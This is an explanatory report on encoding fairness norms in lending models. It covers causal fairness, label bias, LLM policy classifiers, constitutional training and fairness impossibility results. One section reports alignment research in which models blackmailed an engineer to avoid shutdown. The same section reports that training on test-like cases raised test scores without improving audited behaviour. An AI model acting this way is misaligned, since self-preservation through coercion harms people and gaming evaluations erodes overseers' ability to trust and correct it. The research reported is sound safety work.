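Loan files also contain letters and notes, for which no one has a causal graph. In *Counterfactual Latent Representations*, Kestel and Kern (2026) propose translating part of a language model's internal representation of a text into a few named variables with an explicit graph, then training a second network to change the representation according to that graph. An auditor could then inspect the causal assumptions separately from the language model. This approach may perform worse than training everything together.

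### Causal models that nobody can check

Kusner and colleagues concede that the equations behind counterfactuals are "in general unfalsifiable", even with experiments on every variable. Suppose, for example, that half the people in each group repay their loans, and half have some unobserved trait. In one causal model, people with the trait repay and the others default, whatever their group. In a second model, this holds for group A, but in group B the people without the trait repay and those with it default. Both models predict 50% repayment in each group, even if someone could assign people to groups at random. But changing a person's group would always change whether they repay in the second model, and never in the first.

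Later work has not removed the problem. *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (2023) lists it as a limitation of its method, and the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that counterfactual quantities often cannot be computed from data. According to *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022), the common assumption that background factors are independent of one another often rules out the correct counterfactuals.

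Kusner and colleagues answer that avoiding counterfactuals also has a drawback. A rule about the average effect of a protected attribute can be satisfied even if a model discriminates against half the people and in favour of the other half. Anyone who claims that this hasn't happened is implicitly making a counterfactual claim. They prefer to state the assumptions openly and to revise the model if new data contradict it. This makes the assumptions easier to criticise, though they may still be false. They also point to a method for approximately satisfying counterfactual fairness under several competing models at once.

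A more practical answer is *sensitivity analysis*, which measures how much a conclusion would change if the bias were larger or smaller. The bank may not know how many creditworthy people in group B its officers marked down, but it may be confident that the number was no more than 80. The copying model then approves between 71% and 100% of the creditworthy people in that group, compared with 100% in group A. Only 20 such mistakes, 5% of group B, would create a gap of 9 points. The gap in approval rates is 20 points however many mistakes the officers made, because calculating it requires no record of creditworthiness.

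*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) applies this reasoning to COMPAS, the tool that scores defendants. The data used to test COMPAS record whether police rearrested someone, not whether the person reoffended. The difference probably matters little for violent crime but may matter a great deal for drug crime. Surveys suggest that white Americans use or sell drugs at least as often as Black Americans, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

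Some people had dismissed the tool's unequal error rates as a by-product of unequal rearrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues therefore assumed that white defendants had reoffended as often as Black defendants and that police had missed the additional white reoffenders, who made up 12% of white defendants. The gaps in error rates remained, and they grew for most ways of dividing the undetected reoffenders between high and low scores. For simplicity, the main analysis assumed no false arrests and accurate records for Black defendants, but the method also works without those assumptions.

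In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) automated such calculations for many fairness measures and kinds of bias. They judged that about two-thirds of the standard data sets they examined used a questionable stand-in for the outcome of interest. Demographic parity was the most robust measure and predictive parity the most fragile. In one test on the Adult data set, a model trained to satisfy equalised odds could have violated it to the maximum possible extent if 5% of the labels were wrong and 5% of the population were missing.

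That is a worst case, and the real violation may be far smaller. Fawkes and colleagues point out that adding assumptions narrows the range, but that unrealistic assumptions give false security. They recommend first running the analysis with as few assumptions as possible, so that everyone can see which later assumption produces the conclusion.

### What it means to change someone's race or sex

A second objection is that treating race as a cause is confused, even in a verified graph. Some statisticians hold that there is "no causation without manipulation", and nobody can manipulate a person's race. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) reports the usual reply, that we can reason about changes we cannot carry out. For example, we can say what would happen to the tides without the moon.

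*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) makes a different argument, which that reply does not answer. Causal models assume *modularity*, meaning that one mechanism can be changed without changing the others. In the paper's example, a graph might have an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" and another to "believes in the resurrection". But attending Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, in the way that two hydrogen atoms are part of a water molecule. If all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, the category itself would have changed, and there would be no reason to expect it to have the same effects.

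Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex and race are similar. In a well-known case from the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. Within departments the gap vanished, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The standard causal analysis separates a direct effect of sex on admission from an indirect effect through choice of department, and treats only the direct one as discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means as a social status, so an analysis that sets it aside excludes some of what makes sex discrimination wrong before anyone assesses fairness.

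*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion by elimination. If race does not exist, a counterfactual has nothing to change. If race is a social construct, it may not be possible to change it without also changing the society that constructs it. That perhaps leaves only the view that race is a biological attribute, which few people who work on discrimination would accept.

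Kusner and colleagues had already responded to part of this objection. They regard "changing race" as shorthand for many more specific changes, each possible on its own even if no one could make them all together. Experimenters already make one such change, to the race an employer perceives, when they send out identical job applications under different names. This is a good defence of studying perception, but it is weaker for the income equation above, where the counterfactual applicant has lived a whole life in the other group and the bank would have to decide which parts of that life to change.

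Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want to keep using diagrams, but they want researchers to draw what makes up a social category, so that people can argue about which of those parts a decision may rely on. They do not turn this into a training method. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) stays closer to existing practice and proposes counterfactual criteria that do not depend on intervening on the protected attribute. On the law school data, using these criteria instead of counterfactual fairness could lead to choosing a different model.

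The objection largely doesn't apply to the label-bias program. Its bias probability compares how officers marked creditworthy people in groups A and B, so no one has to imagine an applicant belonging to the other group. The bank could measure part of the bias by showing officers the same file under different names. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that most interpretations of such experiments make the same mistake as the causal graphs, because a name conveys more than an isolated trait. But if officers mark the same finances lower under one name than another, their marks depend on something other than finances, whichever account of race is right.

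## Giving norms to language models as text

The methods above require someone to turn a norm into a formula, a restriction on the model's structure or a causal graph. A developer can instead give the norm in ordinary sentences to a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. The developer can include the sentences with each case, train the model on a document of principles, or train it on a large collection of everyday judgements.

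### Supplying the policy with each case

Suppose the bank wants to find notes in which a loan officer treats an applicant's district as a reason for refusal. It can write a policy and give it to a language model with each note. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) uses a policy format that would suit this task. A policy in this format defines the subject, lists violations and exceptions, and gives some borderline examples. The paper's classifier, also called CoPE, takes the policy and one piece of text and outputs 0 or 1 as its verdict.

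The note "District 5, the usual problems, decline" would violate the bank's policy, but "No proof of address in district 5, ask again" would not. If the bank later wants the policy to also cover remarks about parental leave, it adds a sentence. The classifier then applies the new version to the next note without retraining.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of openly available models, works in much the same way but writes out its reasoning before giving a label. OpenAI's technical report on the pair, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), describes a test in which each model received several policies at once and had to give the right label under all of them. The larger safeguard model did so for 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking and 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b, the model from which OpenAI developed the larger safeguard model.

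These percentages understate how often the models are right on a single policy. OpenAI does not give the number of policies per text, but if there were five and a model's errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time. On a simpler test with texts that OpenAI had published in 2022, both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 score of 82.9%.

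OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform a model that reasons from the policy. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends reasoning from the policy when developers have too few examples to train a classifier for each risk, or when they care more about explainable labels than about speed. The bank's notes fit the first case, since nobody has labelled them.

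Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE on contradictory examples to keep it from learning a general sense of what looks offensive and ignoring the policy. For each subject, such as hate speech or drug sales, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions, then made smaller changes to some of these, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups. The same post could be a violation under one version and acceptable under another, so the model could get both labels right only by using the policy's text.

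This works only if each policy gives a clear answer. The team had a language model reword each policy, labelled the same posts under both wordings, and revised the policy until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 score above 0.9. They also left out criteria that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true. A bank could therefore use this method to check whether a note gives the district as a reason, but not whether the officer was prejudiced.

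CoPE, with 9 billion weights, had a higher F1 score than the much larger GPT-4o on hate speech (91% against 87%) and harassment (73% against 30%). Most of the test labels came from the same labelling process as the training data, which probably helped CoPE. On Ethos, a hate speech collection from other researchers, the two models tied at 84%.

### Whether the label follows the policy

A classifier can give the right label without using the policy, because it has already learned from its training data which texts people usually object to. One way to detect this is to delete the rule that a text violates and check whether the label changes.

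Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tried this with small models in *LPG*. Once they had deleted the relevant rule, the text no longer violated anything on the list, so the right answer was "safe". A general-purpose model with 4 billion weights gave that answer in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard, a model trained specifically to apply written policies, gave it in only 36%. When the researchers deleted the whole list, the same models called almost everything safe. DynaGuard's verdicts thus seem to have depended more on whether there was a list than on which rules were in it.

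The order of the rules also affected accuracy, although it doesn't change their meaning. DynaGuard's accuracy was 82% with the rules in their original order and averaged 74% across three orderings. Li and colleagues built a model that has to cite the number of the violated rule with each verdict, so a reviewer can check that specific rule.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the same images under different policies. Its test set pairs each of 265 images with an average of 7.55 sets of policies. Nearly every image is acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others. For example, a medical website might allow a picture of a naked body that a family website would block. Models get credit on the flip score in the table only if their verdict on an image changes correctly with the policy.

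| Classifier | Accuracy, first set of policies | Flip score | Accuracy, second set of policies | Flip score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0% | 2.0 | 50.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 42.7 | 68.9% | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1% | 45.4 | 78.3% | 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3% | 73.8 | 69.9% | 70.4 |
| People | 88.0% | – | 90.0% | – |

Giving every image the same verdict would be right about half the time, and Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, did barely better than that. Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard on pairs that consist of the same image under a policy that blocks it, $q^+$, and a policy that permits it, $q^-$. If $s$ is the model's score for "unsafe" and $m$ is the margin that the researchers require, one of the penalties is

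$$\max\big(0,\ m - [s(q^+) - s(q^-)]\big).$$

With a margin of 0.5 and scores of 0.7 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.4. Sill and Abu-Mostafa used similar pairs to train for monotonicity, but varied the applicant's finances within each pair rather than the norm.

PolicyShiftGuard was trained on policies from the same families as the first set, but not on the second set. It still handled flips best on the second set, though Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate overall. Training a model to follow some policies therefore does not guarantee that it will follow new ones equally well.

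The benchmark's correct answers came from a program that applied each policy to facts about the image, such as whether it contained a real weapon. Balagopalan and colleagues found that people who judge directly whether something breaks a norm tend to be more lenient than this kind of procedure. The scores therefore measure how well models apply a policy literally, which may not be what the policy's supporters want.

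Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-Guard*, tested how their classifier responds when someone edits a single rule, for example by cutting the longest permitted storage time for data from 90 to 30 days. The classifier labels each case "compliant" or "violation" and, separately, "safe" or "unsafe". They tried it on 30 cases in which the edit changed the right answer and 30 in which it did not. The compliance label was right both before and after the edit in only 21 of the 30 cases where the answer changed, but in all 30 where it stayed the same. The safety label was right in all 30 cases where the answer changed but in only 24 of the others, because the classifier kept labelling six permitted 14-day storage periods unsafe.

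The two outputs come from the same network and the same text, so a bank that edits a rule should test the output it relies on. It should also check which parts of its system receive the rule. In Jev-Guard, a separate component decides whether to allow an action and does not use the classifier's rules, so editing one of those rules changes the warning but not the decision.

Another approach is to change the examples instead of the instructions. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that adapts to a new policy entirely by updating a library of cases. This may be easier than finding the right wording, but the norm is again implicit in past decisions, and a reader has to infer it.

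### Policies with many rules

Real policies often contain dozens of rules. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with a written policy. The model must list every rule that the conversation violated. At the first of three levels, each rule stands alone. The second adds exceptions and conditional requirements. The third uses invented concepts, defined in the policy, so that a model cannot rely on what it already knows about safety rules. The table shows how often each model's list was exactly right.

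| Model | Level 1 (16 rules on average) | Level 2 (29 rules) | Level 3 (33 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that exceptions and conditions make the task substantially harder. But the longer list of rules alone could explain most of GPT-5.5's fall between the first two levels. A model that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right in 52% of cases and all 29 right in 31%. GPT-5.5 may therefore have been about as reliable on each rule at both levels, although most models' mistakes shifted towards the exceptions. The same calculation gives 26% for the third level, twice the actual figure, so the unfamiliar concepts caused additional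 errors.

gpt-oss-safeguard showed a different weakness. When Zhang and colleagues asked it about one rule at a time and gave it the relevant parts of the policy, its score at the second level rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. A bank with a long policy should probably do the same, although it would then pay for one query per rule.

Some of the mistakes came from matching words without checking what the speaker meant. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a chatbot as endorsing a forbidden claim when the chatbot had only quoted or denied it. In the bank's case, a model making a similar error would flag an officer who wrote "I gave no weight to the district".

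Some of the apparent errors may be errors in the benchmark, because language models wrote its conversations, policies and labels. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with more than 90% of the labels. More recent models may do better, and more computation helps. On a subset of the cases, running Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, a program that lets it work in many steps, raised its score at the second level from 33% to 41%.

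Deleting or editing a rule is a better test of whether a model uses it than reading the model's written reasons, because it measures whether the rule affects the label. OpenAI warns that the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can include invented language that does not reflect the policy it received. *ConsisGuard* (2026) identifies a related failure, in which a classifier's verdict does not follow from its reasoning about the policy. Models may also write down less of their reasoning as they improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the reasoning into words.

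### Training on written principles

Developers can also use a written document to change the model itself. The best-known method, introduced by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI* (2022), has two stages. In the first, a model answers a difficult request, criticises its answer using a written principle, and then rewrites the answer. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. If the principle were "give applicants the real reason for a refusal", the model might replace "you do not meet our criteria" with "you missed four payments last year".

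In the second stage, the model produces pairs of answers, and a language model chooses the answer in each pair that better fits a principle. Another model learns from these choices to score answers, and reinforcement learning then makes highly scored answers more likely. People write the principles, but they no longer have to label each answer as harmful or harmless.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) replaced Anthropic's earlier list of short, separate principles. It is a long document that mostly explains why Claude, the company's language model, should behave in certain ways. It also keeps a few firm rules for especially high-stakes cases and sets priorities for when aims conflict. Anthropic uses it to produce and select training material, so a revision, unlike a change to a prompt, affects the model only after more training. In *Claude's new constitution*,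 Anthropic acknowledges that the model's outputs might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested which kinds of training material work by measuring how often a model misbehaved in three fictional situations. Each situation offered an unethical way to reach a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials on average. The researchers then trained it further on different sets of conversations. The sizes of these sets are given in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

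| Additional training | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI declines to misbehave in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more explanation of its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second and third rows of the table, the AI behaves the same way but gives different reasons. To get fuller explanations, the researchers generated the responses with an added instruction, such as to act openly and within established rules, and removed it before training. The model thus learned to respond as if the instruction were present.

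In the advice conversations, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. They still worked as well as the largest set of direct examples, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. To write them, the researchers divided the constitution into sections and had Claude draft a problem for each, improve the draft and write a response. Claude then checked the whole conversation against the relevant section and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without this last step, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%, so the written principles had little effect until a model had applied them carefully to particular cases.

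In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further tests, the benefits of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts about the models' intended behaviour before showing them examples of it. Two models shown identical examples could still adopt different values, depending on the texts. A document can therefore help when the examples fit more than one value. The same difficulty arose with learned concepts, where 27 readings fitted all of the bank's decisions. If the examples show a model refusing loans to people with unverified income, they fit both "protect the bank" and "protect people from debts they cannot repay", and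 a written explanation can favour one of them.

Other results are less encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues report that training directly on situations like the test improved the test score without improving behaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in situations very different from the test far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

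The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues described the training material that carried over best among the many sets they tried, while Lindsey described such training in general. The advice conversations that Kutasov and colleagues used show that training can have wide effects, but a developer cannot assume it will. None of these experiments involved scoring loan applicants, so a bank that uses a model with a published constitution still has to test whether the principles affect its own decisions.

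### Collections of everyday norms

Most everyday norms are not in any policy. Social Chemistry 101, which Forbes and colleagues published in 2020, contains over 290,000 rules of thumb that crowdworkers wrote about ordinary situations. For someone who wants to call the police on their neighbours, one rule is that people should report crimes.

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) combined material from this collection with three other sources to make the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. The researchers used it to train Delphi, a language model that answers questions about whether an action is acceptable. Human raters accepted about 92% of Delphi's answers on new examples, but those examples came from the same sources as the training data. Visitors to a public demonstration asked stranger questions, and Delphi approved of committing genocide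 if it made everybody happy. The mention of happiness probably outweighed the rest of the sentence, since such mentions usually accompany things people approve of.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objected to the idea behind Delphi as well as to its errors. Delphi's developers called it descriptive, meaning it reported what people think. The critics answered that a model generating moral judgements "cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms". They also argued that a description of a society should include conflicting opinions, whereas Delphi gives a single judgement on each question.

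The developers replied that Delphi was a research prototype and should not give anyone moral advice. They also argued that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, so leaving ethics out of their training would not make them neutral. This is a good reason to study the problem, but it does not answer the objection. A system that learns from social knowledge, such as "Most of these crowdworkers consider this rude," and produces norms, such as "This is rude," has the same weakness as the copying model.

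A later version of Delphi combines the learned judgements with explicit moral rules. For example, a rule against killing can override an answer that depended on cheerful wording. People can again read the norm and dispute it separately from the data. The system still relies on a learned model to recognise that a situation involves killing, which is easy for "genocide" but harder for an indirect description.

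### Comparing text with formulas

Text can express norms that nobody has a formula for. The bank could instruct a model to consider whether illness explains a missed payment, or to write refusals that do not humiliate the applicant. Staff, regulators and applicants can read these instructions and propose changes. When the text is part of the prompt, a change takes effect immediately.

But some norms with simple formulas are hard to enforce through text. A language model that assesses one file at a time has no access to approval rates. If the bank instructed it to approve both groups equally often, it might favour one group by an amount nobody chose. Group cut-offs remain more reliable for the equal-rates norm, and a gate for refusals remains more reliable for the review norm.

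A bank can state the repayment norm in a prompt or build it into a network by restricting the weights. Suppose the bank uses a prompt and tests the model on 300 randomly generated pairs of applicants who differ only in their repayment record. If the model ranks every pair correctly, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such pairs violate the norm. This estimate may not hold for applicants whose files look different from the generated ones. With the right weight restrictions, a network never violates the norm for any pair.

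A filter on the model's output cannot always close this gap. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. If no such algorithm exists, a filter that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. This limit does not affect "no refusal without review", which a program can check in two columns of a table. It also does not explain most of the errors in the tests above, because those tests used finite lists of cases with known answers. Unclear wording and unreliable application are more immediate problems for the bank.

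If the bank uses a formula, it has to decide in advance whether one payment missed last month is worse than three missed five years ago. If it uses a sentence about "a better repayment record" instead, the language model judges this separately for each applicant, and its answers may be inconsistent. They may also change when the supplier releases a new version of the model, even if the bank hasn't edited the sentence. The bank should therefore keep its test pairs and run them again after every update.

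## Norms that conflict or are disputed

A bank can word each of its norms clearly, test its model after every update and still find that the model can't satisfy them all. Sometimes the norms are mathematically incompatible. In other cases, people disagree about what the records measure, what the law requires or who should choose the norm.

### Three measures that cannot all be equal

Suppose the bank treats the officers' marks as the true record of who is creditworthy, and its model makes some mistakes. The bank wants both groups to have the same true positive rate, false positive rate and share of approvals that are correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed how these measures depend on each other and on a group's base rate, here the share of its members who are creditworthy.

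Take a group of $N$ applicants with base rate $p$. If the model approves a share $t$ of the creditworthy ones, it makes $Npt$ correct approvals. If a share $v$ of all approvals are correct, the total number of approvals is $Npt/v$, so $Npt(1-v)/v$ of them are wrong. Dividing the wrong approvals by the $N(1-p)$ uncreditworthy applicants gives the false positive rate:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-v}{v} \cdot t.$$

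The factor $p/(1-p)$ is 2.33 in group A, where the officers marked 70% of applicants creditworthy, and 1 in group B, where they marked 50%. If $t$ and $v$ are the same in both groups, the false positive rate in group A is therefore 2.33 times the rate in group B. When $t$ and $v$ are both 80%, the bank approves 84 of the 180 uncreditworthy applicants in group A (47%) and 40 of the 200 in group B (20%).

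The bank can make any two of the measures equal, at the expense of the remaining one. Each cell gives group A first.

| What the bank equalises | True positive rate | Approvals that are correct | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives and correct approvals | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 47% / 20% |
| True and false positives (equalised odds) | 80% / 80% | 90% / 80% | 20% / 20% |
| Correct approvals and false positives | 34% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% |

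Every row is open to objection. In the top row, an uncreditworthy applicant is more than twice as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) describes how equal true positive rates are compatible with predictive parity only if the false positive rates differ, as they do here. Under equalised odds, 20% of the approvals in group B are mistakes, compared with 10% in group A, which gives the bank a reason to charge group B more. In the bottom row, the bank refuses 276 of the 420 creditworthy people in group A.

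Chouldechova used the formula to explain the dispute about COMPAS, where the positive prediction is "high risk". In her data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the true positive rates were equal and the "high risk" labels were equally reliable for both groups, those base rates would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was nearly 2, because COMPAS also labeled a larger share of Black reoffenders than white reoffenders "high risk".

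She then calculated how unequal error rates affect time served. If a "high risk" label adds 12 months to a sentence, and the false positive rates of two groups differ by 20 percentage points, people who would not have reoffended serve an average of 2.4 months longer in the group with the higher rate. Such a calculation can help people choose which measure to give up, though it doesn't determine the choice.

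Another argument for equal error rates concerns incentives. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a result by Jung and colleagues for cases where people decide whether to obey a rule based partly on how a classifier will treat them. If the evidence about people looks the same across groups, the classifier that maximises compliance also has equal error rates. In the top row of the table, being creditworthy raises a person's chance of a loan by 33 percentage points in group A and by 60 in group B. With equalised odds, it raises the chance by 60 points in both groups.

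Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds too. A group's approval rate is $pt + (1-p)f$, where $p$ is the share of its members who are creditworthy, $t$ is its true positive rate and $f$ is its false positive rate. Equalised odds requires $t$ and $f$ to be the same in both groups, so the approval rate is $0.7t + 0.3f$ in group A and $0.5t + 0.5f$ in group B. These are equal only if $t = f$, which means the model approves uncreditworthy people at the same rate as creditworthy ones. Smola and Smola prove a general version for scores. When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of these three requirements: the distribution of scores is the same in both groups, the distribution among people with the same outcome is the same in both groups, and a given score means the same chance of a good outcome in both groups.

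### When the conflict disappears or shrinks

The theorem is usually stated with two exceptions: equal base rates and a perfect model. For the three measures in the table, the second exception also covers some imperfect models. If none of the bank's approvals are wrong, the false positive rate is zero in both groups, even if the model refuses many creditworthy people.

The two groups in the loan example may actually have equal base rates. If officers marked down 80 people in group B who would have repaid, the base rate is 70% in both groups. A model with $t = v = 0.8$ then has a false positive rate of 47% in each group, which removes the conflict. The bank faces the choices in the table only if it trusts its officers' marks.

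Otherwise, the bank may be able to meet all three norms approximately. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum et al., 2023) counts the combinations of error rates that satisfy all three within a tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, it finds many combinations as long as base rates differ by less than about 20 points, especially when the base rates are near 50%.

The loan example is at the edge of that range. Suppose a better model approves 336 creditworthy and 18 uncreditworthy applicants in group A, and 160 creditworthy and 17 uncreditworthy applicants in group B. The true positive rate is 80% in both groups, the false positive rate is 10% in A and 8.5% in B, and 94.9% of approvals in A and 90.4% in B are correct. All the gaps are under 5 points. A model can't keep the gaps this small while approving about 80% of creditworthy people if only about 80% of its approvals are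 correct.

Bell and colleagues also searched five real data sets for selections of people that met the tolerance, with 30% of the selected people being mistakes. The data covered 16 prediction tasks. Some of the results were:

| Prediction task | Base rates | Share of people one could select fairly |
|---|---|---|
| Loan default in Taiwan | Women 21%, men 24% | Any |
| Maths exam in Ukraine | Rural 40%, urban 28% | 5% to 90% |
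| Diabetes in Bangladesh | Women 90%, men 45% | 5% to 10% |
| German exam in Ukraine | Rural 27%, urban 9% | None |
| Ukrainian exam in Ukraine | Girls 4%, boys 11% | None |

The last row shows that a small difference in base rates can still be a problem when the outcome is rare. The successes are also weaker evidence than they look, because the search program picked people directly, using their true outcomes. This proved that a suitable list of people exists, but a bank has to find one from applicants' files.

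Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate how much unfairness remains when a model can't meet every norm exactly. They consider scores that are right on average across the whole population, and measure two kinds of unfairness. *Imbalance* is a difference in average score between people in different groups who have the same outcome. *Miscalibration* is a difference in outcomes between people in different groups who have the same score. With suitable weights, the two add up to

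$$\text{mean squared error} \times \big( P(A \mid \text{creditworthy}) - P(A \mid \text{not creditworthy}) \big).$$

Group A makes up 68% of the creditworthy applicants and 47% of the others, so the bracket is 0.20. The model that sees only the group gives group A a score of 0.70 and group B a score of 0.50. Its mean squared error is 0.226, which makes the total 0.046. All of this total is imbalance. Each score is correct for its group, but a creditworthy person scores 0.20 higher in group A than in group B. If the bank gives everyone 0.62 instead, the imbalance disappears, but the score is too low for group A and too high for group B. This increases the error, so the total rises slightly to 0.048.

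A change that leaves accuracy the same can therefore only turn one kind of unfairness into the other, while a more accurate model reduces the total. Elzayn and Goldin found that many existing fairness methods mostly convert one kind into the other. However, violations in opposite directions cancel out, so the total can be small even when two violations are large.

The bank can also apply different norms at different stages. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* cites work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar on when a bank can use scores that mean the same thing in both groups and still make decisions with equal error rates. This is useful if some people rely on the scores and others on the decisions. Approvals would still be correct less often in group B than in group A.

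### Two views of what the data measure

The choice between these norms often depends on a belief about the records. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) separate the qualities a decision should depend on, which they call the *construct space*, from the recorded features, which they call the *observed space*. A college might want to admit people with perseverance but have only a survey score. The bank wants to know who is willing and able to repay, but it has income, past debts and officers' marks.

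Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so any guarantee about the whole decision process depends on an assumption. Friedler and colleagues examine two such assumptions. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that differences between people in the records closely match the real differences. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups hardly differ in the qualities that matter, whatever the records show.

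The assumption that records are accurate and the assumption that groups are equal provably support different kinds of method. If the records are accurate, people who really are similar have similar records, so treating similar records alike also treats those people alike. If the groups are equal, giving them similar outcomes avoids distorting the relationship between them. Either kind of method can fail when its assumption is false. For example, if group A really is more reliable and a bank equalises approval rates anyway, it will refuse some people in group A who are more reliable than people it approves in group B.

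The best argument for trusting the records is that lenders can check them against what happens later. A loan that someone can't repay harms both the borrower and the bank, and treating groups as equal doesn't make the loan more affordable. People also have a claim to be judged on their own finances. A careful saver in group A can reasonably object if the bank refuses her because of an assumption about group averages.

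One argument for equality is that measurements can be less valid for one group. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that verbal questions in the SAT, a US college admissions test, functioned differently for African-American students. Where people have good reason to suspect such bias, taking the records at face value is also an assumption, and it harms the people whom the records underrate. A second argument applies even if the records are accurate. The economist John Roemer holds that people should be held responsible for their effort and choices but not for circumstances of birth. On this view, even a real difference in income shouldn't count against applicants if it comes from the schools available to them as children.

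Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for both arguments because the mathematics is the same. But the first argument makes a factual claim about the groups and the second states a norm, so evidence that few refused applicants repaid loans elsewhere would weaken only the first. A bank that relies on the second still has to justify accepting the expected defaults.

The truth may also lie between the two assumptions. If officers under-rated 40 people in group B, its base rate is 60%, so the groups do differ, but by less than the records show.

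### Law as a disputed source of norms

Lawyers and officials dispute which norm the law requires a bank to follow, and the answer can change within a year. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B implements it. From 1977, the regulation referred to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. A practice with such an impact could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Under this test, the bank might have had to justify the copying model because of its ratio of 0.71.

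In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule, effective July 21, 2026, that amended Regulation B to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate impact liability. According to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency had already told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

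According to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*, the CFPB contends that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) lacks the language that provides for disparate impact liability in some other anti-discrimination laws. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) replies that Congress, the courts and regulators have consistently taken the opposite view for 50 years.

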